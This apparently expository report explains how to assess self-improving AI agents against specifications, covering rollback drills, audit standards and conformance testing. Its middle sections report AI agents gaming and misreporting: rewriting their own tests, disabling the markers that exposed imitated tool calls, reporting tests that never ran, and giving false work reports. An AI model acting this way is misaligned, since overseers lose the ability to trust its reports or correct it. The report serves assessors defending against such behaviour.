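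One Praxa report covered 139 test cases that check which tools the system offers its language model for a given request. The test gate showed no failures because it does not count known problems, which accounted for all 27 of the cases that failed. Such exemptions can be sensible, but they mean that a gate showing no failures is not evidence that the system passed its tests. The overall pass rate of 81% was also raised by 63 older cases, all of which passed, while only 49 of the other 76 did. The tests followed an older route through the software, not the one the documentation gives for ordinary chat, so even a perfect score would not have shown how the current route selects tools.

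Another record was supposed to show how long each tool call took. The 99th percentile of the recorded times was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or nearly 25 days, which is the largest number the field can hold. The 121 calls with exactly this value were ones where the user's device had never reported back, and a later clean-up had apparently entered the time since the call began. Among calls that the server tracked to completion, the 99th percentile was about 38 seconds. Deleting the 121 extreme values only lowers the overall 99th percentile to a little over five days, because other abandoned calls remain. If a rollback function used this field to detect slow service, abandoned calls could trigger a rollback when nothing was wrong. An operator who raised the threshold to stop the false alarms might then miss a real slowdown.

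Missing values can also change a verdict. Suppose a specification required at least 95% of the calls that the server completed to take 30 seconds or less. Of the 7,068 completed calls with a recorded time, 98.6% meet that limit. Another 437 have no recorded time. If all of those took longer than 30 seconds, the share for all completed calls would be 92.8%, and if none did, it would be 98.7%. The required 95% lies between these two figures, so the verdict is inconclusive.

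A third set of records came from a trial of compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model has less to read. Praxa had set a limit of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each request, but one request contained 10,790. According to the trial's own report, the software tried to enforce the limit by estimating the number of tokens as the number of bytes divided by four, but the estimate was too low.

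In the same trial, compaction reportedly cut the input to the next request by 94%, but the saving was 47% when the request that triggered compaction was also counted. The system also passed five checks of whether it retained facts and safety rules after compaction. However, the surrounding software had put some of that information back into the conversation, so only two facts tested what compaction had preserved. An assessor could conclude that the whole system retained the information, but not that the compaction function did.

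### Testing a rollback that has never fired

Suppose a company's support agent rewrites its own prompts, keeps notes about customers and sends them emails. Its replies are normally 93% correct. The operator has configured a rollback for whenever accuracy falls below 85%, but accuracy has not fallen that low in eight months, so the rollback has never been triggered. The operator offers the setting and a written rollback plan as evidence that rollback works.

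The assessor needs a change that is bad enough to trigger the rollback but harmless to customers. One option is a prompt that makes the agent leave the order number out of its replies, which the accuracy check counts as an error. The test can run on a full copy of the system with invented customers and a mailbox that the assessor controls. If it has to run on the live system, the operator can confine the faulty prompt to test accounts, provided the accuracy check measures those accounts separately. Otherwise, a few bad replies among thousands of good ones might not lower the measured accuracy enough to trigger the rollback.

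A working test gate would block this prompt before release, so the assessor would be testing the gate rather than the rollback. The operator therefore has to insert the prompt after the gate. The operator and the assessor should record this exception in advance so that nobody later mistakes it for a violation.

Before the test, the assessor notes which version is answering on each route and copies the agent's memory. The assessor also prepares a fixed set of questions to ask the agent before, during and after the fault. Because the versions answer these questions differently, the assessor can tell which one is in service without relying on the system's ledger.

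The time to restore includes detecting the fault, ordering the rollback and completing it. Suppose the faulty prompt goes live at 9:10 on Monday, and the accuracy check runs once a day at 9:00. The check detects the fault on Tuesday morning, and the old prompt returns eight seconds later. The operator can accurately say that rollback takes eight seconds, but the fault would have affected customers for 23 hours and 50 minutes, or more than 950 replies at 40 requests an hour. A specification that limits the time to restore should therefore state whether that time is measured from the fault, its detection or the rollback order. The draft specification recommends daily checks just after a change and weekly checks later, so a fault that appears in an older change could last for a week.

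When the ledger records the rollback as complete, the assessor asks the prepared questions again on every route, such as web chat and email, because a conversation that began under the faulty prompt may still be using it, and a server may have kept a copy of that prompt.

Restoring the earlier prompt does not undo what the agent did under the faulty one. To trace the effects on memory, the assessor can have the faulty prompt instruct the agent to add an invented product code to every customer note. After the rollback, the assessor searches the memory for the code and asks questions that should make the agent look up those notes. If the agent repeats the code, the rollback has not fully restored its earlier behaviour. The improver may also have stored the faulty replies as examples to learn from, in which case a later prompt could bring the fault back.

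Emails in the test mailbox show what has already left the system. If the specification requires the operator to list the people affected and send corrections, the assessor checks whether the list matches the mailbox.

The drill may produce a different verdict for each requirement. The system might restore the prompt as required but exceed its time limit and leave the notes uncorrected. If the specification does not mention memory, the leftover notes do not violate it, but the assessor should still report them because the operator may have assumed that rollback removed them.

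A second drill can check that the function does not reverse changes unnecessarily. A slightly worse prompt that lowers accuracy to 90% should stay in service, since the threshold is 85%. A function that reversed it might also reverse useful changes because of ordinary variation in accuracy.

Breaking something that a safeguard depends on is also a useful test. Creadore and Woakz describe a Praxa test with seven tools in which the system could not save a record it was supposed to make before acting. The existing code acted anyway in all seven cases. A proposed replacement stopped in all seven, though Praxa had not tested it in the full product. A test with the record store working would not have exposed the difference.

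The number of drills needed for a verdict is a statistical question, but Naik and colleagues' scheme requires assessors to repeat each scenario at least five times, and the safeguard must work every time. To test step limits, assessors use tasks that would otherwise never end, such as one with a tool that always fails. To test error reporting, they inject at least ten faults and require the agent to tell the user or the calling program, not just a log, what it did and did not do.

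### How auditors separate design from operation

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether a procedure is sound and whether people follow it. *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, calls the first design effectiveness and the second operating effectiveness. A control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Its design is effective if it would prevent or detect errors when competent, authorised people operated it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

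The support agent's rollback plan could fail a test of its design or of its operation. A plan that triggers only on slow replies is poorly designed, because it would miss replies that are fast but wrong. A plan with the right trigger could still fail in operation if nobody had connected it to the accuracy check.

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control, from the least evidence to the most: asking staff about it, watching it operate, inspecting documents and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The useful documents are those a control produces as it operates, such as signed approvals, whereas a manual is evidence of the control's design. A rollback that has never been triggered has no operating records to inspect, so the assessor has to run it.

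The standard does allow auditors to rely on inquiry alone for the remaining months of the year, but only if they tested the control earlier in the year and there is little risk that it has since stopped working. They must consider, among other factors, whether the controls have changed significantly. An assessor could seldom use this exception for a function that the improver can modify.

AS 2201 also explains why eight quiet months are not evidence that the rollback works. The severity of a weakness depends on whether the control could reasonably fail to catch an error, not on whether an error has occurred. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. The standard is more lenient than many specifications because it lets auditors treat a control as effective despite occasional lapses, whereas a requirement that covers "every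 change" allows none.

Companies that provide services such as cloud storage often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses their controls over matters such as security and privacy. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 1 report applies to a single date and does not assess whether the controls operate effectively. A Type 2 report usually covers 12 months. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it must include an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period, and a description of the auditor's tests and their results. Readers can see from that description whether the opinion rests on inquiry or documents, which the comparison does not prohibit.

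In an example from a Cloud Security Alliance article, an auditor testing for a Type 2 report samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access. A policy requiring revocation would not be enough. This method works because people leave companies regularly, but if a rollback never fired, the auditor would have nothing to sample.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses similar questions for computer security in its SP 800-53A guide. NIST (2022) describes the guide as a way to verify that controls exist, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. The guide (*800-53a*) defines three methods. Examining means reading, inspecting or observing something. Interviewing means discussing it with people, partly to find out where the evidence is. Testing means operating it under specified conditions and comparing the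 actual results with the expected ones.

NIST is less strict about relying on documents or interviews than the PCAOB is about relying on inquiry alone. Assessors usually need not apply every method to every item, and the quality of the result depends on how well they justify their choice of methods. "Examined" can therefore mean that someone read the rollback plan or watched a rollback, so a report should state which.

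NIST's possible findings are also less precise than the three verdicts used for conformance. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the same methods and allows only "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" covers both a possible fault and a lack of information. A rollback that has never been tested could therefore receive the same finding as one that failed its drill and needs repair, although the untested one needs a test.

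### What developers' documents leave out

The documents AI developers publish about how they keep their models within the rules also have gaps. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from how a model acts, from process evidence, which comes from what its developer does to make it follow the rules.

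Chan's main example of a gap in process evidence is Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025, Grok made frequent antisemitic comments, which Chan attributes to an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The xAI risk framework of 20 August 2025 describes no measures to prevent such changes. xAI may have had some anyway, but an assessor who based tests on the framework alone would not have tested for the kind of change that, by Chan's account, caused the July incident.

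This is partly because such frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, while a behaviour specification covers much more. Documents about testing can also be incomplete. Chan points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses isolated environments and avoiding data loss, but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

Even a complete account may describe only what a developer intended to do. Chan therefore proposes that developers publish both the process they planned and the one they carried out. An unexplained difference could indicate a lack of effort, though plans change, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. For a self-improving system, an assessor could compare the planned rollback drills with records of those carried out.

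Chan also recognises that behavioural evidence has limits. Users may not realise that a model has manipulated them, and short tests can miss problems that arise only in very long conversations. For some rules, waiting to observe a violation could allow the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Process evidence is valuable in these cases because it can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

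### When design evidence is enough

An assessor can use a design document to decide what to test. The support agent's rollback plan identifies the accuracy check, the threshold and the router, and the assessor can test each of them. Ross and Pillitteri accordingly treat material from a system's design and development as the initial evidence for a claim of compliance.

Reading the design can also reveal a violation without a test. If a specification requires a rollback function and the running system's complete code contains none, the system violates the specification. The assessor must have seen all the code, however, because an assessment can change with the evidence selected. When language models regraded the 30 agents in Naik and colleagues' study from the same evidence, 27 got the same level as before. When the models saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did.

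The strongest argument for design evidence is that tests cover only some cases, while a system's structure can rule out a behaviour in all of them. For example, a specification might require that no task run for more than 50 steps. Running a thousand short tasks would provide little evidence about the longest possible one. But if the code counts every step, stops at 50 and offers no way to reset the counter, the limit also applies to untested tasks. Naik and colleagues accept this kind of argument. Their scheme gives credit for a framework's default step limit if the agent's code leaves it in place, though the higher levels still require runs in which the limit takes effect.

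The argument holds only if its assumptions are true of the running system. The counter must include every kind of step. If an agent limited to 50 steps can use each one to start a helper with its own limit of 50, the helpers can take 2,500 steps in total. A step limit also does not limit time, since a single step could wait forever for a reply. The improver must not be able to change the limit or the counter. One such assumption failed in Praxa, where the software compared the token limit with an estimate that was too low.

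| Design argument | What it covers if its assumptions hold | What the assessor still has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The code stops every task after 50 steps | All tasks, including untried ones | The running code matches the code examined, helpers count towards the total, and a task that cannot finish stops at 50 |
| The agent's database login can only read | Every attempt to delete data through that login | The live agent uses this login and has no other, and a trial deletion fails |
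| The agent's computer has no route to the internet | Every direct upload, whatever the agent intends | A trial connection fails, and no tool can pass data on through another computer |
| A proof shows that the rollback code always selects the previous approved version | Every sequence of changes that the proof's model allows | The running code matches the proved code, and the version list it receives is correct |

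Knowing the design sometimes makes a complete test possible. The draft specification's table has ten proposal states, so there are 90 conceivable moves from one state to another. If the code that enforces the table uses only the current state and the requested one, an assessor can try all 90 moves and confirm that the code refuses every one the table does not list. Without that knowledge, the 90 results would be only a sample, because the code's response might also depend on the time of day or on who made the request.

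Proof and structural limits are most useful for prohibitions, such as never deleting a table, and for small components with precise rules. They are less useful for a requirement such as "customers receive correct answers", which depends on a language model's behaviour and on facts outside the system. In either case, the assessor needs evidence that the running system matches the design that was examined. Chan mentions one possible source, a signed statement from the hardware that would let outsiders verify that the system prompt in use matches the published one. This might slow the system down, and it would show only which prompt was running, so the assessor would still have to test how the agent behaved with that prompt.

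## Can the system's own tests and reports count as evidence?

Much of the evidence an operator can offer comes from the system itself. The improver may have written the tests that each change had to pass, and the agent may have written the report on how the change performed. An assessor can use this evidence, but a passed test is weaker evidence when the same system wrote both the test and the change.

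### How a self-written test loses its meaning

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the improver of its support agent misreads this as 30 days from the order. It rewrites the agent's prompt to state the rule more clearly and adds ten tests. One test expects the agent to refuse a return from a customer who ordered the goods 35 days ago and received them 20 days ago. The agent refuses, and all ten tests pass. The improver did not try to cheat, but its tests only check that the prompt matches its own reading of the policy, so they can't show that the reading is wrong.

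Over many rounds, an improver that keeps whatever passes can also make the test easier instead of making the agent better, for instance by choosing simpler cases or lowering the pass mark. This often takes less work than improving the agent. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, distinguish this from exploiting a flaw in a fixed test. When a system rewrites its own tests, the tests can change along with the behaviour they check.

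A test can also be wrong even if it never changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics system that accepted a new skill only after it passed several checks, including trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One check used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached something, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues also examined 90 studies of systems that their developers call recursively self-improving. They found 14 in which the system changes its own evaluator, and 8 of those had no fixed outside reference.

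### Agents that rewrote their programs and their tests

Guo and colleagues measured how far results on self-written tests can differ from real performance. They had seven language models write programs that play five Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the current program, the feedback so far and the test results, then submitted a new program and new tests. The researchers scored the final program on 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games behaved differently in ways the model could not observe. For example, they sometimes repeated the previous move instead of making the new one.

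The self-score runs from 0 to 1 and usually reflects the share of its own tests that a program passes. The final self-score was at least 0.70 in all 35 pairs of model and game, but in 15 of them the final program played worse than random button-pressing. Six of these 15 were in Pong, where the programs lost every point but fell only slightly below random play, because the lowest possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7. In Seaquest, GPT-5.5's program had a perfect self-score but scored 0 in the game, against 68.4 for random play. No program matched the human reference score in any game.

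Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all its own tests throughout, so the test results did not reveal either drop.

The hidden differences between the games make this a hard test, and the figures cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary self-written tests mislead. But a deployed system also meets conditions that its tests left out, and high self-scores did not predict which programs would cope with such conditions.

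### Remedies from inside and outside

Guo and colleagues tried three remedies that left the model in control of its tests. The first allowed the model to edit its tests only if the edits made them stricter. The second required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. The third used the model's own tests to decide whether to keep each change, and restored the earlier program and tests if the change failed.

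They also tried an outside audit, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The old and new programs both play a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those used for the final score. The new program replaces the old one unless its average score is lower by more than a small allowance. For example, if the old program averages 14 and the allowance is 1, the new one needs at least 13. The model learns only whether the audit accepted the change. If the audit rejects the change, the earlier program and tests are restored. In another variant, the model also sees the audit scores.

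The table gives the real Breakout scores after the final round, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat trivial baseline | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit with scores disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
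| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Allowing only stricter tests left four of the six models with a lower average than they had with no protection. A test can become stricter about unrepresentative cases. Requiring programs to beat a trivial baseline also left four of the six with a lower average, and a program can meet that requirement while playing worse than its predecessor.

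Every model had its highest average under the sealed audit, and disclosing the audit scores matched that average for only one model. A model that sees the scores can start to optimise for them. But single runs varied widely, so the size of any one difference is uncertain. For example, Doubao's average of 35.1 under the sealed audit came from runs about 52 points apart.

The internal remedies look better when every method gets the same number of attempts. In a smaller Breakout comparison with equal attempts, four models averaged 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with their own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The models therefore got most of the improvement without an outside audit.

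In MsPacman, Pong and Space Invaders, the sealed audit improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons and lowered it in one. In the other two, both in Pong, the score stayed at −21. An audit can stop a model from discarding a good strategy, but the model has to find that strategy first.

A sealed audit can also accept a harmful change. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one new program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the worse program stayed in place. Guo and colleagues found the error only because they had kept a further set of games that neither the model nor the audit used. An assessor needs a similar set of held-out tests.

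### Why similar-looking evidence forces errors

GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score of 1.00 in five of the six Breakout conditions, although its real average in those five ranged from 5.4 to 15.2. Someone with only the self-scores could not have told the better programs from the worse ones. Guo and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any gate that relies on evidence the system can access.

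Suppose 98% of harmless changes pass all the system's own tests, but so do 90% of harmful ones. If the operator accepts every change that passes and rejects the rest, they will wrongly reject 2% of the harmless changes and wrongly accept 90% of the harmful ones. These two error rates add up to 92%. Rejecting half of the passing changes at random would reduce the share of harmful changes accepted to 45%, but it would raise the share of harmless changes rejected to 51%, for a total of 96%. Rejecting everything gives a total of 100%. No rule that uses only these test results can bring the total below 92%, because the pass rates for harmless and harmful changes differ by only 8 percentage points.

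The general argument has the same steps. Let A be the set of results on which the gate accepts a change. Write P₊(A) for the probability that a harmless change produces such a result, and P₋(A) for the probability that a harmful one does. The false-rejection rate α and the false-acceptance rate β are then

α = 1 − P₊(A)

β = P₋(A)

and their sum is

α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

The difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest gap between harmless and harmful changes in the probability of any result that the gate could observe. It follows that

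α + β ≥ 1 − TV

In the example, the total variation distance is 0.08, so the two error rates add to at least 92%, and at least one of them must be 46% or more.

Self-produced evidence could still be useful under this bound. If harmful changes usually failed the system's tests, TV would be large and both error rates could be small. But nobody can calculate TV from the self-scores alone, because that requires knowing which changes were harmful. The number of harmful changes that reach users also depends on how many the improver proposes, so the bound alone does not determine it.

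Evidence from outside the system has to meet the same standard. If harmful and harmless changes pass an audit equally often, the audit adds no evidence, even if the system never sees it. Guo and colleagues also point out that the bound does not imply that their audit is the only remedy or the smallest one that would work.

### When the outside judge shares the bias

A game produces a score, but many requirements concern open-ended work such as written answers. The outside audit may then rely on another language model, which can make the same mistakes as the judge inside the system.

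Chen and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. The inside judge's score is the true quality of the work plus a bias, b, and some random error. The outside judge's score is the true quality plus λb and its own random error, where λ measures how much of the bias the two judges share. If λ is 0, the outside judge does not share the bias, and if λ is 1, it shares all of it. Provided the outside judge's remaining error averages zero,

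audited gain − true gain = λ × E[b(final) − b(initial)]

where E stands for the average over possible runs.

Suppose two judges mark a support agent's answers out of 100, and both favour confident wording. The true quality rises from 60 to 62, but the wording becomes much more confident, so the inside judge's bias grows from 5 points to 25. The score it gives rises from 65 to 87, a gain of 22. An outside judge with λ = 0.6 has 0.6 times that bias, so its score rises from 63 to 77, a gain of 14. The audit therefore overstates the true gain of 2 by 12 points, which is 0.6 times the 20-point growth in the inside judge's bias.

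A constant bias cancels out of this formula, but it can still mislead an assessor who applies a fixed pass mark. If the specification requires 75 points, an assessor who relies on the outside judge's score of 77 would pass an agent whose answers deserve 62.

Choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee a small λ. Chen and colleagues explain that an assessor can estimate λ only against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled examples. If a system revises its own judge, its scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and they can rise simply because the judge has become more lenient.

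Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a shared bias. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgements. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model was right far more often, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

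Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. One panel passed an answer only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all accepted it. Across three runs, it still passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. In the run with the lowest rate, it passed 55%. The panel members made related errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent votes.

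Telling the judge to recompute the answer helped much less than making it write down its own answer first. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted about 89% of the trained model's wrong answers under its ordinary instructions, and 72% when Zhou told it to recompute. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the problem has a definite answer. An assessor could use it to check whether a customer is due a refund, but not to grade a summary.

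### Test results from tests that never ran

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case of false test results in a self-improving system's logs. The system is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of working versions. When its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. One log contains a test command, results showing six passed tests and the conclusion that the repair worked, but the model had not run any tests.

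The researchers asked the system to fix this fault. Their software wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran, so if those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. A version could score up to 2 points. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent.

One version reached a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the check could no longer recognise an imitated tool call, but the fault remained. Another version left the markers in place and scored 1.67. An assessor who compared only the scores would have chosen the version that had disabled the check. Hiding the checking code did not protect the check, because the agent could still edit the records it used. The edit was easy to overlook because its comment described a switch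 to a "structured format instead of text markers".

Later studies found that false reports persist, though their frequency depends on the task. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 coding agents small jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs, most agents never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. False reports were more common in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents. In one part of the benchmark, the modified agent's account of its own work contradicted the records at least once in 13 of 33 runs.

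Some of the false reports in AgentSWE were wrong about which version had been tested. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. The assessor has to check which version the tests ran on, because checking only that they ran would not expose this error.

An outsider has since used the Darwin Gödel Machine's records to examine its explanations as well. Before most changes, a model reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested whether the new version repaired that task more often than its parent's other failures, as it should if the failure guides the change. In 145 changes, the new version repaired the chosen task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The changes may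 still have been useful, since the instructions asked for general improvements, but a plausible diagnosis of a fault is not evidence that the change repaired it.

### What self-produced records are good for

He could run this analysis because the logs record each version's parent, the failure behind each change and the result on every task. Such entries are more useful than an agent's account of what it achieved. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's plan and report, which it wrote, from the log of the tool calls it executed. One file can contain both kinds of record, as the false test results show, so an assessor should find out what produces each entry.

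An assessor can still use an agent's report to decide what to check. If the report states that all tests passed, the assessor should be able to look up the command, the time it ran, the version tested and the output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents' claims with their records in this way. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed the code that sets up a database, but the code discarded every database command. The study starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, so it cannot measure how many false claims users never noticed.

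Self-written tests also remain useful for debugging, and SEAL keeps them for that purpose. An assessor can rerun them on a version they choose to confirm whether the tests ran and what they returned. The system still chose the cases, so the assessor has to add others. The tests' history can help the assessor decide which to add. For example, if one change rewrites a prompt and deletes the test that the old prompt kept failing, the assessor can next test the behaviour that the deleted test covered.

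Failures are usually more informative than passes. In the earlier example, 10% of harmful changes and 2% of harmless ones failed the system's own tests, so a failure was five times as common among the harmful changes, while a pass was only about 1.09 times as common among the harmless ones. The reports in AgentSWE fit this pattern. All nine unsupported reports claimed the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. The sample is small, but it supports taking admissions seriously.

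An admission can still be mistaken. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an agent that correctly finds a security flaw, then accepts a reliable reviewer's misleading warning that its reasoning was probably defective. A rule that withdrew every conclusion the agent doubted would discard this correct finding. Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree may not help, because the agent could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded. Agolli therefore argues that a negative self-assessment should prompt further checking but should not settle whether the conclusion is sound.

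If an agent reports that a rollback failed on Tuesday, the assessor should check the traffic router's log for that day and record a violation if the log confirms the failure. If the log no longer exists, the assessor should include the agent's report when describing the gap in the evidence, because it gives the operator a reason to repeat the rollback under observation.

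## How much observation does a verdict need?

If a router log shows even one untested version serving users, the assessor can record a violation of the rule that every change must first pass the test gate. A thousand properly tested changes cannot show that the system will always follow the rule, because the next change could skip the gate. How much observation a verdict needs therefore depends on the logical form of the requirement and, where the requirement allows some failures, on statistics.

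### What a finite trace can settle

Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, whether or not the bad thing is dangerous. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and the trace up to that moment proves it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every fault in a live change eventually leads to a rollback. No finite trace can refute this requirement, because a missing rollback could still come after the trace ends.

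A deadline makes the rollback requirement a safety property. If rollback must begin within 24 hours of a fault, the assessor can record a violation as soon as 24 hours have passed since the fault without a rollback starting.

A requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further sequence of events would settle it. The rollback requirement is not monitorable without a deadline. A trace can't refute it, because a rollback may still come, and can't confirm it, because another fault may follow.

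| Requirement | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No version ever serves users before it passes the gate | Yes, with one early release | No |
| The operator eventually carries out a rollback drill | No | Yes, with one drill |
| Every fault eventually leads to a rollback | No | No |
| Every fault leads to a rollback within 24 hours | Yes, with one missed deadline | No |
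| Every version released in March passed the gate first | Yes, with one early release | Yes, once March is over, if the records are complete |

If a specification gives only "eventually" as a time limit, the assessor should ask its author for a deadline before observation starts, because a deadline the assessor invents would be a new requirement. Even with a deadline, a fault that appears a few hours before observation ends may remain undecided unless the assessor keeps watching.

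No finite set of replies can prove whether a system meets a requirement that at least 98% of its replies be correct, because any finite set is logically compatible with any long-run rate. Statistics can limit the risk of a wrong verdict but cannot remove it.

### Testing against a formal model

Formal conformance testing compares a system with a model that lists the permitted sequences of inputs and outputs. Tretmans's input-output conformance relation, or ioco, is a standard definition. For an implementation I and a specification S,

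I ioco S if, for every trace σ of S, out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ)

Here σ is any sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification allows, and "out" is the set of outputs that could come next. Silence counts as an output. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) gives an equivalent form closer to what a tester does. The tester follows an allowed sequence, observes one more output, and checks whether the longer sequence is also allowed.

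A small rollback function can serve as an example. Its specification has three states.

| State | What the specification allows | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Silence, until the input "fault" arrives | Restoring |
| Restoring | The output "restored" | Restored |
| Restoring | The output "failed" | Live |
| Restored | Silence | Restored |

A function that responds to every fault with "restored" conforms, even though it never outputs "failed", because ioco only requires its outputs to be among the permitted ones. A function that sometimes stays silent after a fault does not conform, because the specification allows only "restored" or "failed" at that point. In practice, the tester has to decide how long to wait before recording silence, which again means setting a deadline.

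The relation doesn't limit what happens after an input the specification leaves out. Suppose the improver adds a command, "tidy", that deletes the old version. The function can still conform, because no trace of the specification contains "tidy". The specification for a system that can add its own tools and commands therefore needs a rule for unlisted inputs, such as requiring the system to refuse them.

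### Why complete testing needs a fixed machine

Inferring conformance from test results requires an assumption called the testing hypothesis. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) explains that the theory assumes the implementation can be adequately described by a model that can always accept any input. The tester does not need to know this model, but the same model must apply throughout the tests.

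Even a machine that doesn't modify itself can pass any finite set of tests and still be faulty. A rollback function might work 100 times and fail the 101st time because its log is full. To rule this out, the tester needs to know an upper limit on the number of states the machine can have, since a machine needs extra states to keep count of its earlier runs.

Chow's 1978 method uses such a limit. It applies to deterministic machines that the tester can reliably reset. The specification has n states, and the tester assumes that the implementation has at most m. Each test sequence has three parts. The opening inputs take the machine through a transition in the specification, and the suite covers every transition. The middle inputs are meant to expose any extra states, so the suite tries every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs there. The closing inputs identify the state the machine has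 reached, because they produce different outputs in different states. If the implementation really has at most m states and passes every test, it behaves exactly as specified.

The number of middle sequences grows quickly with the number of extra states the implementation may have. With five possible inputs, there are 6 sequences for up to one extra state, 3,906 for up to five, and more than 12 million for up to ten. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) adapts a traditional method of this kind to ioco and shows that, under certain assumptions, a finite suite can be complete for a set of possible implementations chosen in advance. Earlier methods for ioco were mostly nondeterministic and could require an unbounded number of runs.

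A self-improving system violates the testing hypothesis. If the improver rewrites the rollback code between the 40th test and the 41st, the results come from two different machines, and neither has passed the whole suite. Resetting is also a problem because an agent that keeps notes on earlier tests does not return to its starting state.

If an assessor treats the agent, its memory and its improver as one machine with fixed rules and changing contents, the limit on states becomes useless, because one kilobyte of notes can take 2⁸¹⁹² different values. The assessor can instead freeze a version, restore its memory before each test, and draw conclusions about that version alone. Complete testing remains practical for small parts with known states, such as the code that enforces the draft specification's ten-state table.

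For larger systems, engineers often use trace validation, which checks whether traces recorded from running code are possible paths through a formal model. A trace that doesn't fit the model shows where the code and the model differ. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write such models for 48 open-source systems, along with rules that should hold in every state. Their software searched the models for violations of these rules and reproduced each one in the real code, finding 249 bugs.

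A trace that the model accepts is weaker evidence, because a model that permits almost anything accepts almost every trace. To stop agents from writing such models, Cheng and colleagues also search each model for states that the rules forbid. The agents infer the rules from the system's own code, documents and history. For the database MongoDB, they replaced a textbook rule about permanent storage with a weaker one that matched the developers' design. Inferring rules from the system is sensible for finding bugs, but an assessor has to take them from the specification. Otherwise, the assessor would be checking the system against a description of itself.

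### What a run of successes shows

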